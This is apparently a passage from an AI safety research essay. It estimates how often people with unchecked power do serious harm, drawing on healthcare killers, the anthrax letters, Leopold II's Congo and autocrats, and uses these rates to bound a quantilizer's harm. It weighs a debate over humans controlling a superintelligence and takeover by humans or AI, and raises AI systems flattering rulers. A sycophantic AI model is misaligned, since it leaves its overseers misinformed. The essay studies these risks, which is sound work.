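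Nurses and doctors often treat helpless patients with nobody watching, and a death in hospital rarely looks suspicious. This brings them closer than pilots or missile crews to having unchecked power to kill.

*Brave Clarice*, a review of healthcare serial killers, summarises a study by Beatrice Yorker and colleagues of 90 prosecutions around the world, based on a search covering 1970 to 2006. By the time the study was published, courts had convicted 54 people, most of them nurses. *Fourteen Deaths from Suspected Heparin Overdose in an Italian Primary-Level Hospital* cites two reviews in which nurses made up 60 and 86 per cent of the health workers prosecuted or convicted, but there are also far more nurses than doctors.

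About 40 per cent of the cases in the review that reported the 86 per cent figure came from the United States. That is roughly 36 of the 90 prosecutions, or about one a year. If an average of about 2.5 million nurses and doctors worked there, about one in 2.5 million was prosecuted each year. This estimate is rough and leaves out anyone who was never suspected.

Detection can take many years. A public inquiry found that Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients over 23 years. *Canada's Medical Assistance in Dying System can Enable Healthcare Serial Killing* recounts that he falsified records and that clinicians who noticed anomalies didn't believe what they saw. When another doctor finally raised the alarm in 1998, the police found nothing, and Shipman killed three more patients before a victim's daughter reported a forged will. Charles Cullen, an American nurse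 convicted of 29 murders, evaded detection for 16 years despite repeated complaints by changing employers.

In 2019, a German court convicted the nurse Niels Högel of 85 murders, fourteen years after a colleague caught him. *Systematic analysis of homicidal poisonings in Germany* describes how, after the case, the state of Lower Saxony required hospitals to monitor medicines more closely and set up anonymous reporting. These are ordinary precautions, and their absence until then suggests that patients had relied mainly on the decency of staff.

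Prosecutors said that Högel brought patients close to death to impress colleagues by reviving them. *Brave Clarice* lists a craving for attention to one's skills as a trait of such killers, and a high rate of successful resuscitations as a warning sign. A quantilizer that ranked nurses' actions by the number of patients revived could select Högel's, even though most mass killing serves no stated goal.

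Some convictions are wrong, which makes the count too high. A Dutch court gave the nurse Lucia de Berk a life sentence in 2003 after an expert calculated that she had a 1 in 342 million chance of being present at so many incidents by coincidence. Other statisticians later showed that the chance could be as high as about 1 in 25, and a court cleared her in 2010. In England, juries convicted the nurse Lucy Letby of murdering seven babies and trying to kill others. In February 2025 an international panel of medical experts reported finding no evidence of murder in the cases it reviewed, and her lawyers have asked the body that investigates miscarriages of justice to review her convictions.

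Such mistakes are more likely because killers are so rare. Suppose that each year 1 nurse in 100,000 is on duty, by chance, for an alarming cluster of deaths. At 1 known killer per 2.5 million, there would be 25 unlucky nurses for every killer. *Brave Clarice* is right that statistics alone can't prove guilt.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. He had killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

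There are substantial doubts about Ivins's guilt. The FBI had earlier spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government eventually paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. In 2011 a committee of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. In 2014 Congress's auditors criticised the statistics behind the FBI's genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues never believed he did it. But the Justice Department's case also relied on his late nights alone in the laboratory and on his emails and behaviour, so doubts about the genetics do not clear him.

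If Ivins was guilty, checks were missing in two places. The laboratory let him work alone at night, and a panel of psychiatrists who later studied his medical records concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. According to the Justice Department, his vaccine programme was in trouble and the attacks brought it new support. A quantilizer seeking funding for vaccine research might therefore have favoured such attacks too.

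The rate barely depends on whether the FBI was right. Assuming 10,000 Americans at a time have had access to the most dangerous germs and toxins, there have been 250,000 person-years of access since 2001. If the FBI was right, there was one attack by an insider, so the estimate is 1 in 250,000 per year and the upper limit is 4.7/*n*, or about 1 in 53,000. If the culprit came from outside this group, there were no attacks by insiders, and the upper limit is 3/*n*, or about 1 in 83,000. Both limits are a little too high because the count starts in the year of the attack, and an earlier start would add years without attacks.

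### Why these rates do not transfer

| Group | Known cases | Person-years | Yearly rate | Upper limit on the rate | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear staff, 1975–1990 | 0 launches | 1.65 million | 0 | 1 in 550,000 | Several people had to act together |
| Airline pilots, 40 years | 6 crashes | About 6.7 million | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 560,000 | A second pilot, plus medical checks |
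| US nurses and doctors, 1970–2006 | About 36 prosecutions | About 90 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1.9 million | Mostly their own decency |
| US scientists with dangerous germs, since 2001 | 1 disputed attack | About 250,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 53,000 | Vetting, mostly added after the attack |

The upper limits account only for chance, at the same 95 per cent level as the 3/*n* rule. They don't account for undetected killings, wrong convictions or errors in the assumed numbers of people. For clinicians, whose limit looks the most precise, these errors are much larger than the error from chance.

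To see what checks do to such rates, let *w* be the yearly chance that an unscreened person in the job would try to kill many people. Let *s* be the share of such people whom screening and monitoring miss, and *b* the share of attempts that nobody else blocks. The observed rate is then

*w* × *s* × *b*.

Suppose airlines miss a quarter of dangerous pilots (*s*) and crews fail to stop half of all attempts (*b*). The observed rate of 1 in 1.1 million would then imply a *w* of about 1 in 140,000. If both shares were a tenth, *w* would be about 1 in 11,000. For missile crews, *b* is so close to zero that the observed rate would be practically zero whatever *w* was. For someone with neither screening nor colleagues, *s* and *b* are both 1, so that person acts at the rate *w*. If great power makes people worse, the imagined demonstrator's rate might be even higher than *w*.

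Clinicians are the best guide to what happens when *b* is close to 1. If the authorities prosecuted only 1 killer in 100, the true rate would be 1 in 25,000 a year, and 100 new killers would start work or turn to murder every year among American nurses and doctors. That is hard to believe, even after Shipman. Even at that rate, 24,999 of every 25,000 clinicians would go through a year of daily opportunities without becoming killers, though many of them are exhausted, underpaid or angry with their employer.

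## Rulers with few or no checks

Unlike a nurse, who can murder only the patients on a ward, some rulers have had power over millions while hardly anyone could stop them. No one else has had such power, so these rulers come closest to the imagined demonstrator's reach. But they differ in country, period and wealth as well as in power, so simple comparisons between them are unreliable. The best evidence comes from cases where either the ruler or the country stays the same, such as one man who ruled two countries, or one country before and after its ruler's death.

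### One king, two countries

Leopold II became king of Belgium in 1865. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State, a vast territory in central Africa that he never visited. *Leopold II and the Selectorate* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment because the same man ruled Belgium and the Congo at once.

In Belgium, Leopold shared power with a parliament and a cabinet. He resented this and twice removed governments whose policies he disliked, but his record was good for its time. He backed a large public works programme to relieve unemployment and supported an 1889 law banning work by children under twelve.

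Nobody in the Congo could overrule King Leopold II of Belgium. His officials set rubber quotas, and his private army, the Force Publique, enforced them by beating, maiming and killing people. Its members earned low wages plus commission. Officers wanted severed hands as proof that soldiers had killed rebels, so to raise their count, soldiers also cut hands from people who weren't rebels, including children. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed. That number comes from estimates of how far the population fell, which also reflect disease, hunger and fewer births. Nobody took a proper census until the 1920s.

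Bueno de Mesquita attributes the contrast to the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in office. A ruler with $1 million to spend and ten essential supporters can give each of them $100,000. If the ruler needs a million supporters, each would get only a dollar, and building a road will win more loyalty. On this theory, Leopold governed Belgium well because he had to. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's rule in the Congo shows what he was really like, since he could choose how to govern there.

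The same man ruled both places, but they differed in more than the limits on his power. The Congo was also far away, rich in rubber and full of people whom most Europeans considered inferior. To test whether racism explains the difference, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was African, but like Leopold he relied on a small group of supporters, plundered the country and had people tortured. This weakens the racial explanation but does not rule it out, since by Bueno de Mesquita's own figures Leopold's victims numbered in the millions and Mobutu's in the hundreds of thousands.

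The Congo before and after 1908 may be a better test. In that year, international outrage forced Leopold to hand the territory to the Belgian state. The new rulers were still European and far away. Bueno de Mesquita judges that they ruled badly, but much better than Leopold had. Foreign scrutiny and falling demand for wild rubber probably helped too.

As far as anyone knows, Leopold never killed anybody himself. He demanded rubber, paid others according to their results, and left the methods to them. The imagined demonstrator could do the same, so their harm rate has to include harm caused by their orders, even if they never see it.

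### Governors with a friend in London

Britain's colonial governors had great power without having seized it. The Secretary of State for the Colonies, a minister in London, appointed them for six-year terms. In the least restricted colonies, a governor held all executive power and could make laws by proclamation, and London was too far away to supervise the details.

*The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2017) follows 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966. The minister changed about every three years, so a governor could find himself working for a relative, a fellow aristocrat or someone from his old school. When that happened, the same governor in the same colony raised 4 per cent less revenue a year. He also invested less, and newspapers reported more unrest. Xu's summary of the research, *The costs of public sector patronage* (Microeconomic Insights), attributes most of the lost revenue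 to tax exemptions for the settler elite. The gap disappeared after 1930, when an independent board began to oversee appointments.

These governors' formal powers stayed the same, and presumably so did their characters, but a superior's likely reaction to poor work changed. A friendly minister weakened only one check, though, and the effect was modest. Revenue was the Colonial Office's own measure of good performance. It would not reflect forced labour or a massacre, so we can learn little from the 4 per cent figure about how governors treated the people they ruled.

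Some of the damage seems to have lasted. *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu, 2019) found that countries that once had more of these well-connected governors are worse at raising taxes today. The 2017 draft estimates that each extra year under such a governor before 1930 lowered tax revenue in 2010 by 0.7 per cent of national income. Ten such years would lower it by 7 per cent of national income, which seems too large to take literally.

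### What changes when a ruler dies

It is hard to tell whether bad rulers ruin economies or failing economies bring in new rulers. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) address this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents after 1945, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

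If leaders made no difference, growth would change as much around these deaths as it does at other times. In fact the variance of the changes was 31 per cent higher. Let J be the ratio of the two variances, here 1.31, let σ be the standard deviation of a country's yearly growth, about 6 percentage points, and let T be the five years. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders, the effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is

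θ = σ × √((J − 1) / T).

Jones and Olken estimated that leaders' effect on economic growth is 1.5 percentage points a year. For autocrats alone, the effect is 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 23 per cent richer after ten years. They found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. It may also have been stronger for those who had seized power, but the results of their two statistical tests didn't match well on this.

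Growth rose slightly after autocrats died and fell slightly after democratic leaders died, but the difference could easily be chance, so it does not show that autocrats are worse for growth on average. Rulers with few checks vary more in their effect on growth. China's economy grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9 per cent afterwards. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who had set up a one-party communist state. After Machel died in a plane crash in 1986, Joaquim Chissano moved the country towards free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4 per cent a year.

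This pattern fits the theory that power amplifies a person's existing traits better than the theory that it makes everyone worse. Jones and Olken also tested Acton's maxim that power tends to corrupt. If rulers deteriorate in office, growth should recover most after the deaths of long-serving rulers, but the length of a leader's rule did not predict the change in growth. That counts against gradual corruption, at least in its effect on the economy.

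Growth is a poor measure of harm, however, because an economy can boom while its government murders people. Jones and Olken looked for changes in wars and civil wars after leaders' deaths and found nothing unusual, but wars are so rare that the study might have missed a real effect. Designers also can't use growth to find a good ruler to copy, because Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth in *Leader Value Added* and found that few were statistically significant.

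### How often governments kill on a mass scale

Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or politicide (the mass killing of people for their politics) began in 35 of them, or 28 per cent.

As a very rough base rate for rulers, a genocide or politicide began about once in every 160 years of rule. This assumes at most 5,590 years of rule, based on the 130 countries in Jones and Olken's data and the 43 years in Harff's. The rate of known killers among American nurses and doctors was about 1 in 2.5 million a year, more than ten thousand times lower.

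The two rates shouldn't be read as a measure of character, because rulers have armies and enemies, and one order from them sets thousands of people to work. All 35 episodes also began during a war or a collapse, when the government was fighting for survival or had only just taken over. The average includes elected leaders, so the rate for autocrats is probably higher. Still, people with enormous power presided over the worst thing they could do at a rate far above one in a million.

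### Whether power itself is to blame

The political scientist Rudolph Rummel thought power explained most of this killing. Adapting Acton, he wrote that "power kills, and absolute power kills absolutely". He coined the word "democide" for the intentional killing of unarmed people by governments, including by forced labour and deliberate famine.

Rummel's website, *20th Century Democide*, puts the century's total for democide (murder by government) at 262 million. Rummel raised it from 174 million by adding 50 million for deaths in colonies and 38 million for the Chinese famine under Mao, which he had counted as zero before he changed his mind about whether Mao intended people to starve. These two revisions make up a third of the total.

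Harff, in a later assessment of Rummel's work, praises the effort but repeats an old complaint that he almost always chose death tolls near the highest guesses. Her more important objection is that power permits mass killing but doesn't cause it. Saudi Arabia is one of the most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 rebels and suspected supporters in 1989 and 1990.

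The choice of data also affects the answer. *Explaining the onset of mass killing, 1949-87* (Wayman and Tago, 2010) found that regime type generally predicted when democide began but not when genocide or politicide did. One possible reason is that democide, Rummel's broader category, includes labour camps and routine executions, which are a normal part of how dictatorships rule.

"Democracy" also covers several things, and only one of them may matter here. *Rulers as Mass Murderers* (Gates and Aydin, 2006) separated limits on the executive from how many people take part in politics and how openly a country recruits its leaders, and tested all three against cases from both Harff and Rummel. Tighter limits went with less mass killing, while participation and open recruitment made no difference. If that is right, recruiting leaders openly does little to protect people from them. The study can't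 rule out that peaceful countries find it easier to keep limits in place.

Colaresi and Carey (2008), in *To Kill or To Protect*, found that the effect of larger security forces on the risk of genocide depends on whether anyone can restrain the leader. They argue that unconstrained leaders are more likely to use those forces against the public to stay in power. The means to do harm and a lack of checks are therefore more dangerous together than studying each separately would suggest, and the imagined demonstrator has both.

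### What drove rulers to kill

Greed explains Leopold's abuses in the Congo well, and much of the destruction of Native American societies, since settlers wanted the land. A ruler who could get rubber or land without hurting anyone would have less reason to hurt people, though Leopold was already a rich king when he sought a colony.

Fear of losing power is behind many other cases. Harff cites research showing that genocides often follow abrupt changes of power, when new leaders crush their opponents. She also cites work finding that mass killing of civilians is most likely in civil wars where the government faces a major armed challenge. A leader may even use mass violence to root out rivals inside the government, because local officials have to join in or refuse, and their choice shows the leader whom to purge.

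During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China at high speed, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist. The state relied on these reports to take grain from starving villages, and tens of millions of people died as a result between 1958 and 1962. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the Soviet Union, where the party chief of the Ryazan region promised in 1959 to triple meat production in a year. He kept the promise by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock. Production then collapsed, and he killed himself.

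Officials lied during Mao's Great Leap Forward because telling the truth was dangerous. When his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in 1959, Mao purged him and continued it, and the famine got worse. Bueno de Mesquita lists Mao among the autocrats who sincerely wanted to help the poor, but says most such rulers have bad ideas about how to do it.

Harff traces the largest death tolls, in the Soviet Union, China, Nazi Germany and Cambodia, to attempts to remake society according to an ideology. Greed can't explain why the Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist rulers, killed their own loyal officials. In his reply to Acton, Creighton had likewise attributed the Inquisition's persecutions to belief.

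Plain malice, in the sense of enjoying other people's suffering, is easier to find among subordinates than among rulers. Captain Léon Rom of the Force Publique reportedly edged his flower bed with more than twenty human heads. In a ruler like Hitler, who hated Jews and also had a theory about them, malice is hard to separate from ideology.

| Cause | Example | Would complete security and wealth remove it? |
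|---|---|---|
| Greed | The Congo under Leopold | Partly; some people never have enough |
| Fear of overthrow | Purges after a coup | Yes, for as long as the ruler feels secure |
| Bad information | China's famine | Only if the ruler wants to hear the truth |
| Ideology | Nazi Germany, Cambodia | No |
| Malice | Rom's flower bed | No |

### The argument that secure power improves people

In 2026 the AI alignment researcher Seth Herd and a writer who goes by cousin_it debated how risky it would be if a superintelligent AI obeyed one person or a few people. Both would rather that nobody built such a system, or that it followed human morality instead of one person's orders, but they disagree about what the person in charge would do.

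Herd argues that "secure power probably purifies". No ruler has ever been safe, in Herd's account. Most monarchs risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they lost power, and that pressure makes people vicious. Someone with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need for anyone's labour, and could get an honest answer to any question. Making everybody rich would cost this person almost nothing, so even weak goodwill would be enough, and Herd thinks most people wish others more good than ill. Herd also expects the ruler to become a better person over decades of comfort, criticism and reflection.

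He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent. For the people most likely to end up in control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent, and stresses that he is very unsure.

This is a serious argument, because greed and fear explain a lot of the historical record and both might fade. But Herd overstates it when he suggests that famines from mismanagement under dictatorships killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. By Rummel's count, which Harff quotes, Nazi Germany alone murdered about 21 million people, so those famines would need to have killed more than 200 million. Even if one counts only the 5.5 million or so victims of the Holocaust, the famines would need to have killed 55 million, and more once Stalin's executions or the Khmer Rouge's killings are included.

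Leopold's case is also a problem for Herd's argument, because his power was about as secure as a nineteenth-century ruler's could be. At home he was wealthy and in little danger of overthrow, and in the Congo he withstood outside pressure for decades. Herd answers that Leopold wanted money, which a ruler with a superintelligence could get without exploiting anyone.

cousin_it uses Leopold for a different purpose, to argue that rulers treat people worse the larger the gap in power is. In reply to the point about money, he says that a ruler who doesn't need people's labour may not need the people either. The early United States had no use for the labour of Native Americans, and that did not protect them. A ruler who wanted to do good could also force a religion or an ideology on everyone.

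cousin_it also doesn't believe that an AI would advise rulers honestly, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want an AI that flatters them too. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask for flattery deliberately and would remember having asked. But he concedes in a footnote that people avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this may lead rulers to tell their AI to be sycophantic. Mao's treatment of Peng suggests that cousin_it is right about at least some rulers.

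One commenter objected that comfort makes people complacent. People usually examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a ruler with endless entertainment might never do so. The commenter compared this ruler to a three-year-old who gets every wish and never has to grow up.

The same commenter attacked the idea that time is on the ruler's side. Suppose that on any given day the ruler has a small chance ε of making a wish that sets the world on a good path for ever. Given enough days, the wish is almost certain. But the ruler might first do something irreversible and bad, such as altering their own mind in a way that makes the good wish unthinkable. If the daily chance of that is δ, and both chances are small, the good wish comes first with probability

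ε / (ε + δ).

If a ruler is three times as likely to make the bad choice as the good one each day, the outcome is good only a quarter of the time, however long the ruler lives. Patience helps only if good choices are more likely than bad ones, and the two sides disagree about whether they are.

Another commenter pointed out that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with that worry might try to control what everyone believes. Herd replied that the easiest way to be admired is to give people what they want, but agreed that a ruler could also use the AI to make people admire them.

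The experiments on power don't settle the question. Leaders in the Swiss payment game had nothing to fear, yet they took more money when they had more power. Herd would expect the opposite if safety were the only factor. But those leaders could still gain a few dollars, and Herd is describing someone who already has everything.

Timing is a bigger problem than any of these objections for a system that imitates people. Herd mainly tries to predict where a ruler would end up after decades or centuries, and he accepts that the earlier years could be rough. A system that copied a ruler's first year in power would copy the rough part, while making many decisions a second.

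### People who seize power and people who receive it

Herd's range of 1 to 10 per cent applies to people likely to gain control of an advanced AI. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, explains why such people could be unusually bad. Davidson argues that an average human wouldn't try to take over the world, so one should picture the sort of person who would. That person is more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Whether people seize power depends largely on how much they respect the law and other people's rights, so those who do it have shown that they respect these less than most people do.

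Selection of this kind would also explain Herd's range. He has said that fewer than 1 per cent of people, perhaps far fewer, are sadistic towards most others, and that such people are overrepresented in positions of power. His two estimates are compatible if selection multiplies the risk by about ten.

Davidson agrees with Herd that dark-triad people often behave badly because it gets them something, and that a world leader with highly advanced technology would gain less from doing so. He still leans towards thinking that a takeover by humans would be worse than one by AI, partly because humans can be sadistic or vengeful.

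This selection effect doesn't apply to an imagined demonstrator whom the designers picked at random, because that person didn't fight for the position. The closest real cases are rulers who received power from someone else, and their records are mixed.

Juan Carlos inherited most of Francisco Franco's powers in 1975, when he became king of Spain. Within three years the country had held free elections and adopted a constitution that made the monarchy largely ceremonial. Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan in 1972, aged 16. He gave up executive power in 1998, abdicated in 2006 and arranged for the country's first parliamentary elections. But around 1990, during his reign, roughly 100,000 Nepali-speaking people fled Bhutan or were driven out.

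Bashar al-Assad was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, the intended heir to the Syrian presidency, died in a car crash in 1994. Assad succeeded his father in 2000. When protests broke out in 2011, his forces shot demonstrators and later tortured thousands of prisoners to death. He had inherited power rather than fought for it, but his regime had many enemies and he could expect no mercy if it fell.

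A handful of well-known cases can't show how often rulers behave this way, and heirs to a throne are unusual because they grow up being told they are special. Still, the cases suggest that removing ambition isn't enough to prevent abuse when fear remains. A demonstrator who felt completely secure would not have that fear until someone tried to take away their access.

Of the causes of harm by rulers, error and ideology apply most directly to the demonstrator, because neither requires ambition or fear. An ordinary, well-meaning person may have bad ideas about farming and do no harm, because nobody has to follow them, but Mao's killed millions. The demonstrator would be as fallible as anyone else, but their mistakes would have a reach closer to Mao's than to an ordinary person's.

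In one respect, the record of rulers probably makes the demonstrator look too safe. Every ruler has needed other people to carry out orders, and sometimes they refuse, whereas the demonstrator could give the orders to machines. Bueno de Mesquita names Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao, as an example of a civic-minded autocrat, and Deng's reforms helped lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. But in 1989 Deng sent the army against protesters in Beijing. General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the main units, refused to lead his troops into the city and went to prison for it. Other officers obeyed, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

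## Estimating the harm rate of the imagined demonstrator

Most published figures on misconduct count offenders per year, but a quantilizer's guarantee depends on the chance that a single decision is harmful. The conversion is simple arithmetic, while adjusting the result for someone with an AI system's access and no checks is much harder and involves a good deal of guesswork.

### From people to decisions

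Suppose 1 insider in 1,000 commits a serious offence each year, the top of the plausible range, and each insider makes 2,000 decisions a year, about eight per working day. A thousand insiders then make 2 million decisions a year. If the one offender makes a single harmful decision, the harm rate is 1 in 2 million decisions.

Offences usually come in clusters, though. Let *r* be the share of people who offend in a year, *c* the number of harmful decisions each offender makes in that year, and *N* the number of decisions each person makes. The harm rate is

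*r* × *c* / *N*.

A typical fraud lasts about a year. An embezzler who falsified the books once a month for that long would make 12 harmful decisions. One who falsified them twice a week would make about 100, which would raise the harm rate to 5 in 100,000.

The value of *N* depends partly on what counts as one decision. Counting 20,000 small decisions a year instead of 2,000 larger ones would reduce the harm rate per decision by a factor of ten, but the work would be no safer.

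Faster systems make more harmful decisions at the same harm rate. A system that makes one decision a second makes about 31.5 million a year, the same number that 15,800 people would make. At a harm rate of 5 in 10 million, plain imitation would produce about 16 harmful decisions a year, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could produce up to 1,600.

Designers couldn't easily check such a low rate by watching people work. By the rule of three, they would need to see 6 million harmless decisions in a row, or 3,000 years of one person's work, to be fairly confident that the rate was below 5 in 10 million. The largest set of recordings in Carey's experiments contained 3,835 attempts at a simple game. Even if every attempt had been harmless, the true rate could still have been about 1 in 1,300.

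### What to adjust, and by how much

A reasonable starting point is the rough estimate that 1 insider in 10,000 commits a serious, deliberate offence each year, with a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The table gives multipliers for low, middle and high cases. No study has measured serious crime among people with unchecked access, so every multiplier other than 1 is at least partly a guess.

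| Adjustment | Closest reported finding | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected cases | Organisations refer 54% of frauds to the police | 1 | 1 | 1 | Already in the starting range |
| Lost checks | Misconduct 1.1 to more than 50 times as common | 2 | 5 | 20 | Measured mostly for lesser misconduct; a guess for serious harm |
| Power | About twice as many people make selfish choices | 1 | 2 | 5 | Measured for a few dollars; a guess for serious harm |
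| Time in the role | Diplomats' parking violations rose by 30% or sixfold in two years | 1 | 2 | 2 | Guess |
| Selection | 12% of fraudsters had faced an earlier fraud charge | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Guess |
| All combined | | 1 | 20 | 200 | |

Counts of known cases can seriously understate the number of offences. Minnesota's auditor flagged more than 60 times as many police users of the driver's licence database as investigators proved had misused it. But the starting range already allows for missed cases, since its upper end is close to estimates of all fraud, reported or not. Multiplying the range to account for undetected offences would count them twice.

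The multiplier for lost checks depends on why people behave well. It is probably higher for theft than for sabotage, because most saboteurs seem to give little thought to punishment.

A person operating an AI system would also act through a machine, which seems to weaken conscience even when the risk of punishment stays the same. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported ten private die rolls and earned one to six cents for each, depending on the number they reported. About 5 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves cheated. Others had a machine report for them and set its goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". About 85 per cent of this group cheated by choosing a setting short of full accuracy.

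That seventeenfold increase is probably an overestimate, because the researchers counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, and some people may have turned the dial without thinking of it as lying. When participants had to write down which number the machine should report for each roll, about 75 per cent stayed honest. People seem to find it easier to ask for a result than to specify the dishonest act that produces it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* also cites an experiment in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with another person.

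The payment games support a multiplier of about two for power. The high case uses five, one of the bell-curve model's lower figures for rare harms, because the model's highest figure, 65, relies on too many assumptions.

The evidence conflicts on whether people behave worse the longer they hold a role. Diplomats broke more parking rules the longer they stayed, and students lied more in their second session, but economies did no worse under long-serving autocrats than under recent ones. A multiplier of two for time in the role is a compromise between these findings.

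Rejecting past offenders would probably have limited effect, since most people who commit fraud have clean records. The low case assumes that designers can find a better screening method and halve the rate. All three cases assume that the designers choose the demonstrator. Someone who fought for the position could be much worse, perhaps by the factor of ten that reconciles Herd's two estimates for rulers.

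Reach mainly affects the size of the harm, so it isn't in the table. Greater reach could also make harm more likely by raising the possible gain, but the second and third multipliers partly cover this.

### Counting the same effect twice

Multiplying the largest figures for all the adjustments gives an impossible result. The figures are 60 for undetected cases, 50 for lost checks, 65 for power, 6 for time and 10 for selection, and their product is 11.7 million. A starting rate of 1 in 10,000 would then become 1,170 offenders a year for every person.

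The findings overlap, so multiplying these figures by a separate factor for each influence would count some influences twice. According to the approach-inhibition theory, power changes behavior partly because powerful people have less punishment to fear, so a comparison of powerful and powerless people may already include the effect of weaker checks. In the Swiss payment game, extra power also meant a bigger prize. Executives' larger thefts reflect a combination of access, long service and light punishment.

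The private die-roll task is anonymous, so its results already include undetected offences and most of the effect of removing checks. Someone who starts from these results shouldn't multiply by a further factor for either.

A sensible rule is to use each finding once and, where two clearly overlap, take the larger instead of multiplying them. The table doesn't fully follow this rule, because its multipliers for lost checks and power probably still overlap. That is one reason the high case uses 20 for lost checks instead of the diplomats' 50.

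### When harm is both likelier and larger

In the first example of a quantilizer's guarantee, the imagined person had a 1 in 100,000 chance per decision of doing 100 units of harm. The expected harm, k, was therefore 0.001, and the bound at q = 0.01 was 0.1.

If unchecked access makes harm ten times more likely and a hundred times larger, the person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 10,000 units of harm, so k = 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1. The quantilizer's bound rises from 0.1 to 1 / 0.01 = 100 units per decision, a thousand times the original.

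Raising q can't undo this. Even at q = 1, where the system imitates the person, the expected harm is 1 unit per decision, ten times the original bound. Returning to 0.1 would take a q of 10, which is impossible because q can't exceed 1.

The designers would have to reduce k instead, and they have more control over the size of a harm than over a person's character. If a spending limit or read-only access cut the largest possible harm from 10,000 units back to 100, the bound would fall from 100 to 1. But the demonstrator would then lose the unrestricted access that makes the imagined case so dangerous.

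### Low, middle and high cases

The three cases below combine the starting rate, the multipliers, clustering and reach. They assume 2,000 decisions a year. An ordinary offence causes 100 units of harm, as in the first example, and wider reach multiplies that harm by 10, 100 or 1,000.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary insiders who offend each year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
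| Combined multiplier | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| Chance that the demonstrator offends in a year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5 |
| Harmful decisions per offender per year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Harm rate per decision | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Size of each harm (units) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected harm per decision, k | 0.000005 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Quantilizer's bound at q = 0.01 | 0.0005 | 10 | 100,000 |

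The harm rate in the high case is 2 million times that in the low case, so the evidence leaves the rate extremely uncertain. The middle case gives 1 in 100,000, which is coincidentally the figure assumed in the first example.

At a human pace of 2,000 decisions a year, a quantilizer that reached its bound would do serious harm once in 1,000 years in the low case and twice a year in the middle case. At one decision a second, it would do serious harm every 23 days in the low case and every 17 minutes in the middle case. In the high case the guarantee is worthless because it allows serious harm at every decision.

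The middle case implies that about 1 person in 13 would commit a serious offence if they held such access for 40 years, which seems plausible given that nobody could catch them. The high case, in which one person in five offends every year, is closer to how people behave in payment games. It would be reasonable only if people cared as little about real victims as they do about a fellow student losing three dollars. The low case assumes that clear rules, conscience and screening almost completely cancel the effects of power and the lack of checks.

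Mass killing, which none of these cases involves, is much rarer. If 1 person in a million would attempt it each year, the rate is 5 in 10 billion per decision. A system that imitated people at one decision a second would make 15,800 human years' worth of decisions each calendar year, so it would attempt a mass killing about once every 63 years. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 running at the same speed could make up to 1.6 attempts a year. These are averages over many possible demonstrators. A system that perfectly copied a single person who would never kill would not kill at any speed.

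### Do ordinary baselines understate the rate?

The estimate may be too low, most obviously because the figures for insiders come from people who are watched and can reach only a small part of an organisation. The multipliers are supposed to correct for this, but some of the best-measured ones come from parking tickets and snooping in medical records. They could easily be too low for someone who could take over a bank.

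Another reason is that most decisions in an ordinary job offer no chance to do serious harm. An accountant might see a good opportunity to steal in only 20 of 2,000 decisions. Dividing the accountant's thefts by all 2,000 gives a rate a hundred times lower than dividing them by the 20. The imagined demonstrator would have an opportunity to do serious harm at almost every decision.

Some police forces measure behaviour at such moments by staging temptations for their own officers. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from a Geneva centre that advises on police reform, gives the example of sending an officer suspected of theft to a fake burglary where valuables are lying around. New York's police ran 486 tests in 2002, and 54 officers failed, or one for every nine tests. In New South Wales, officers failed 37 per cent of 90 tests in 1999.

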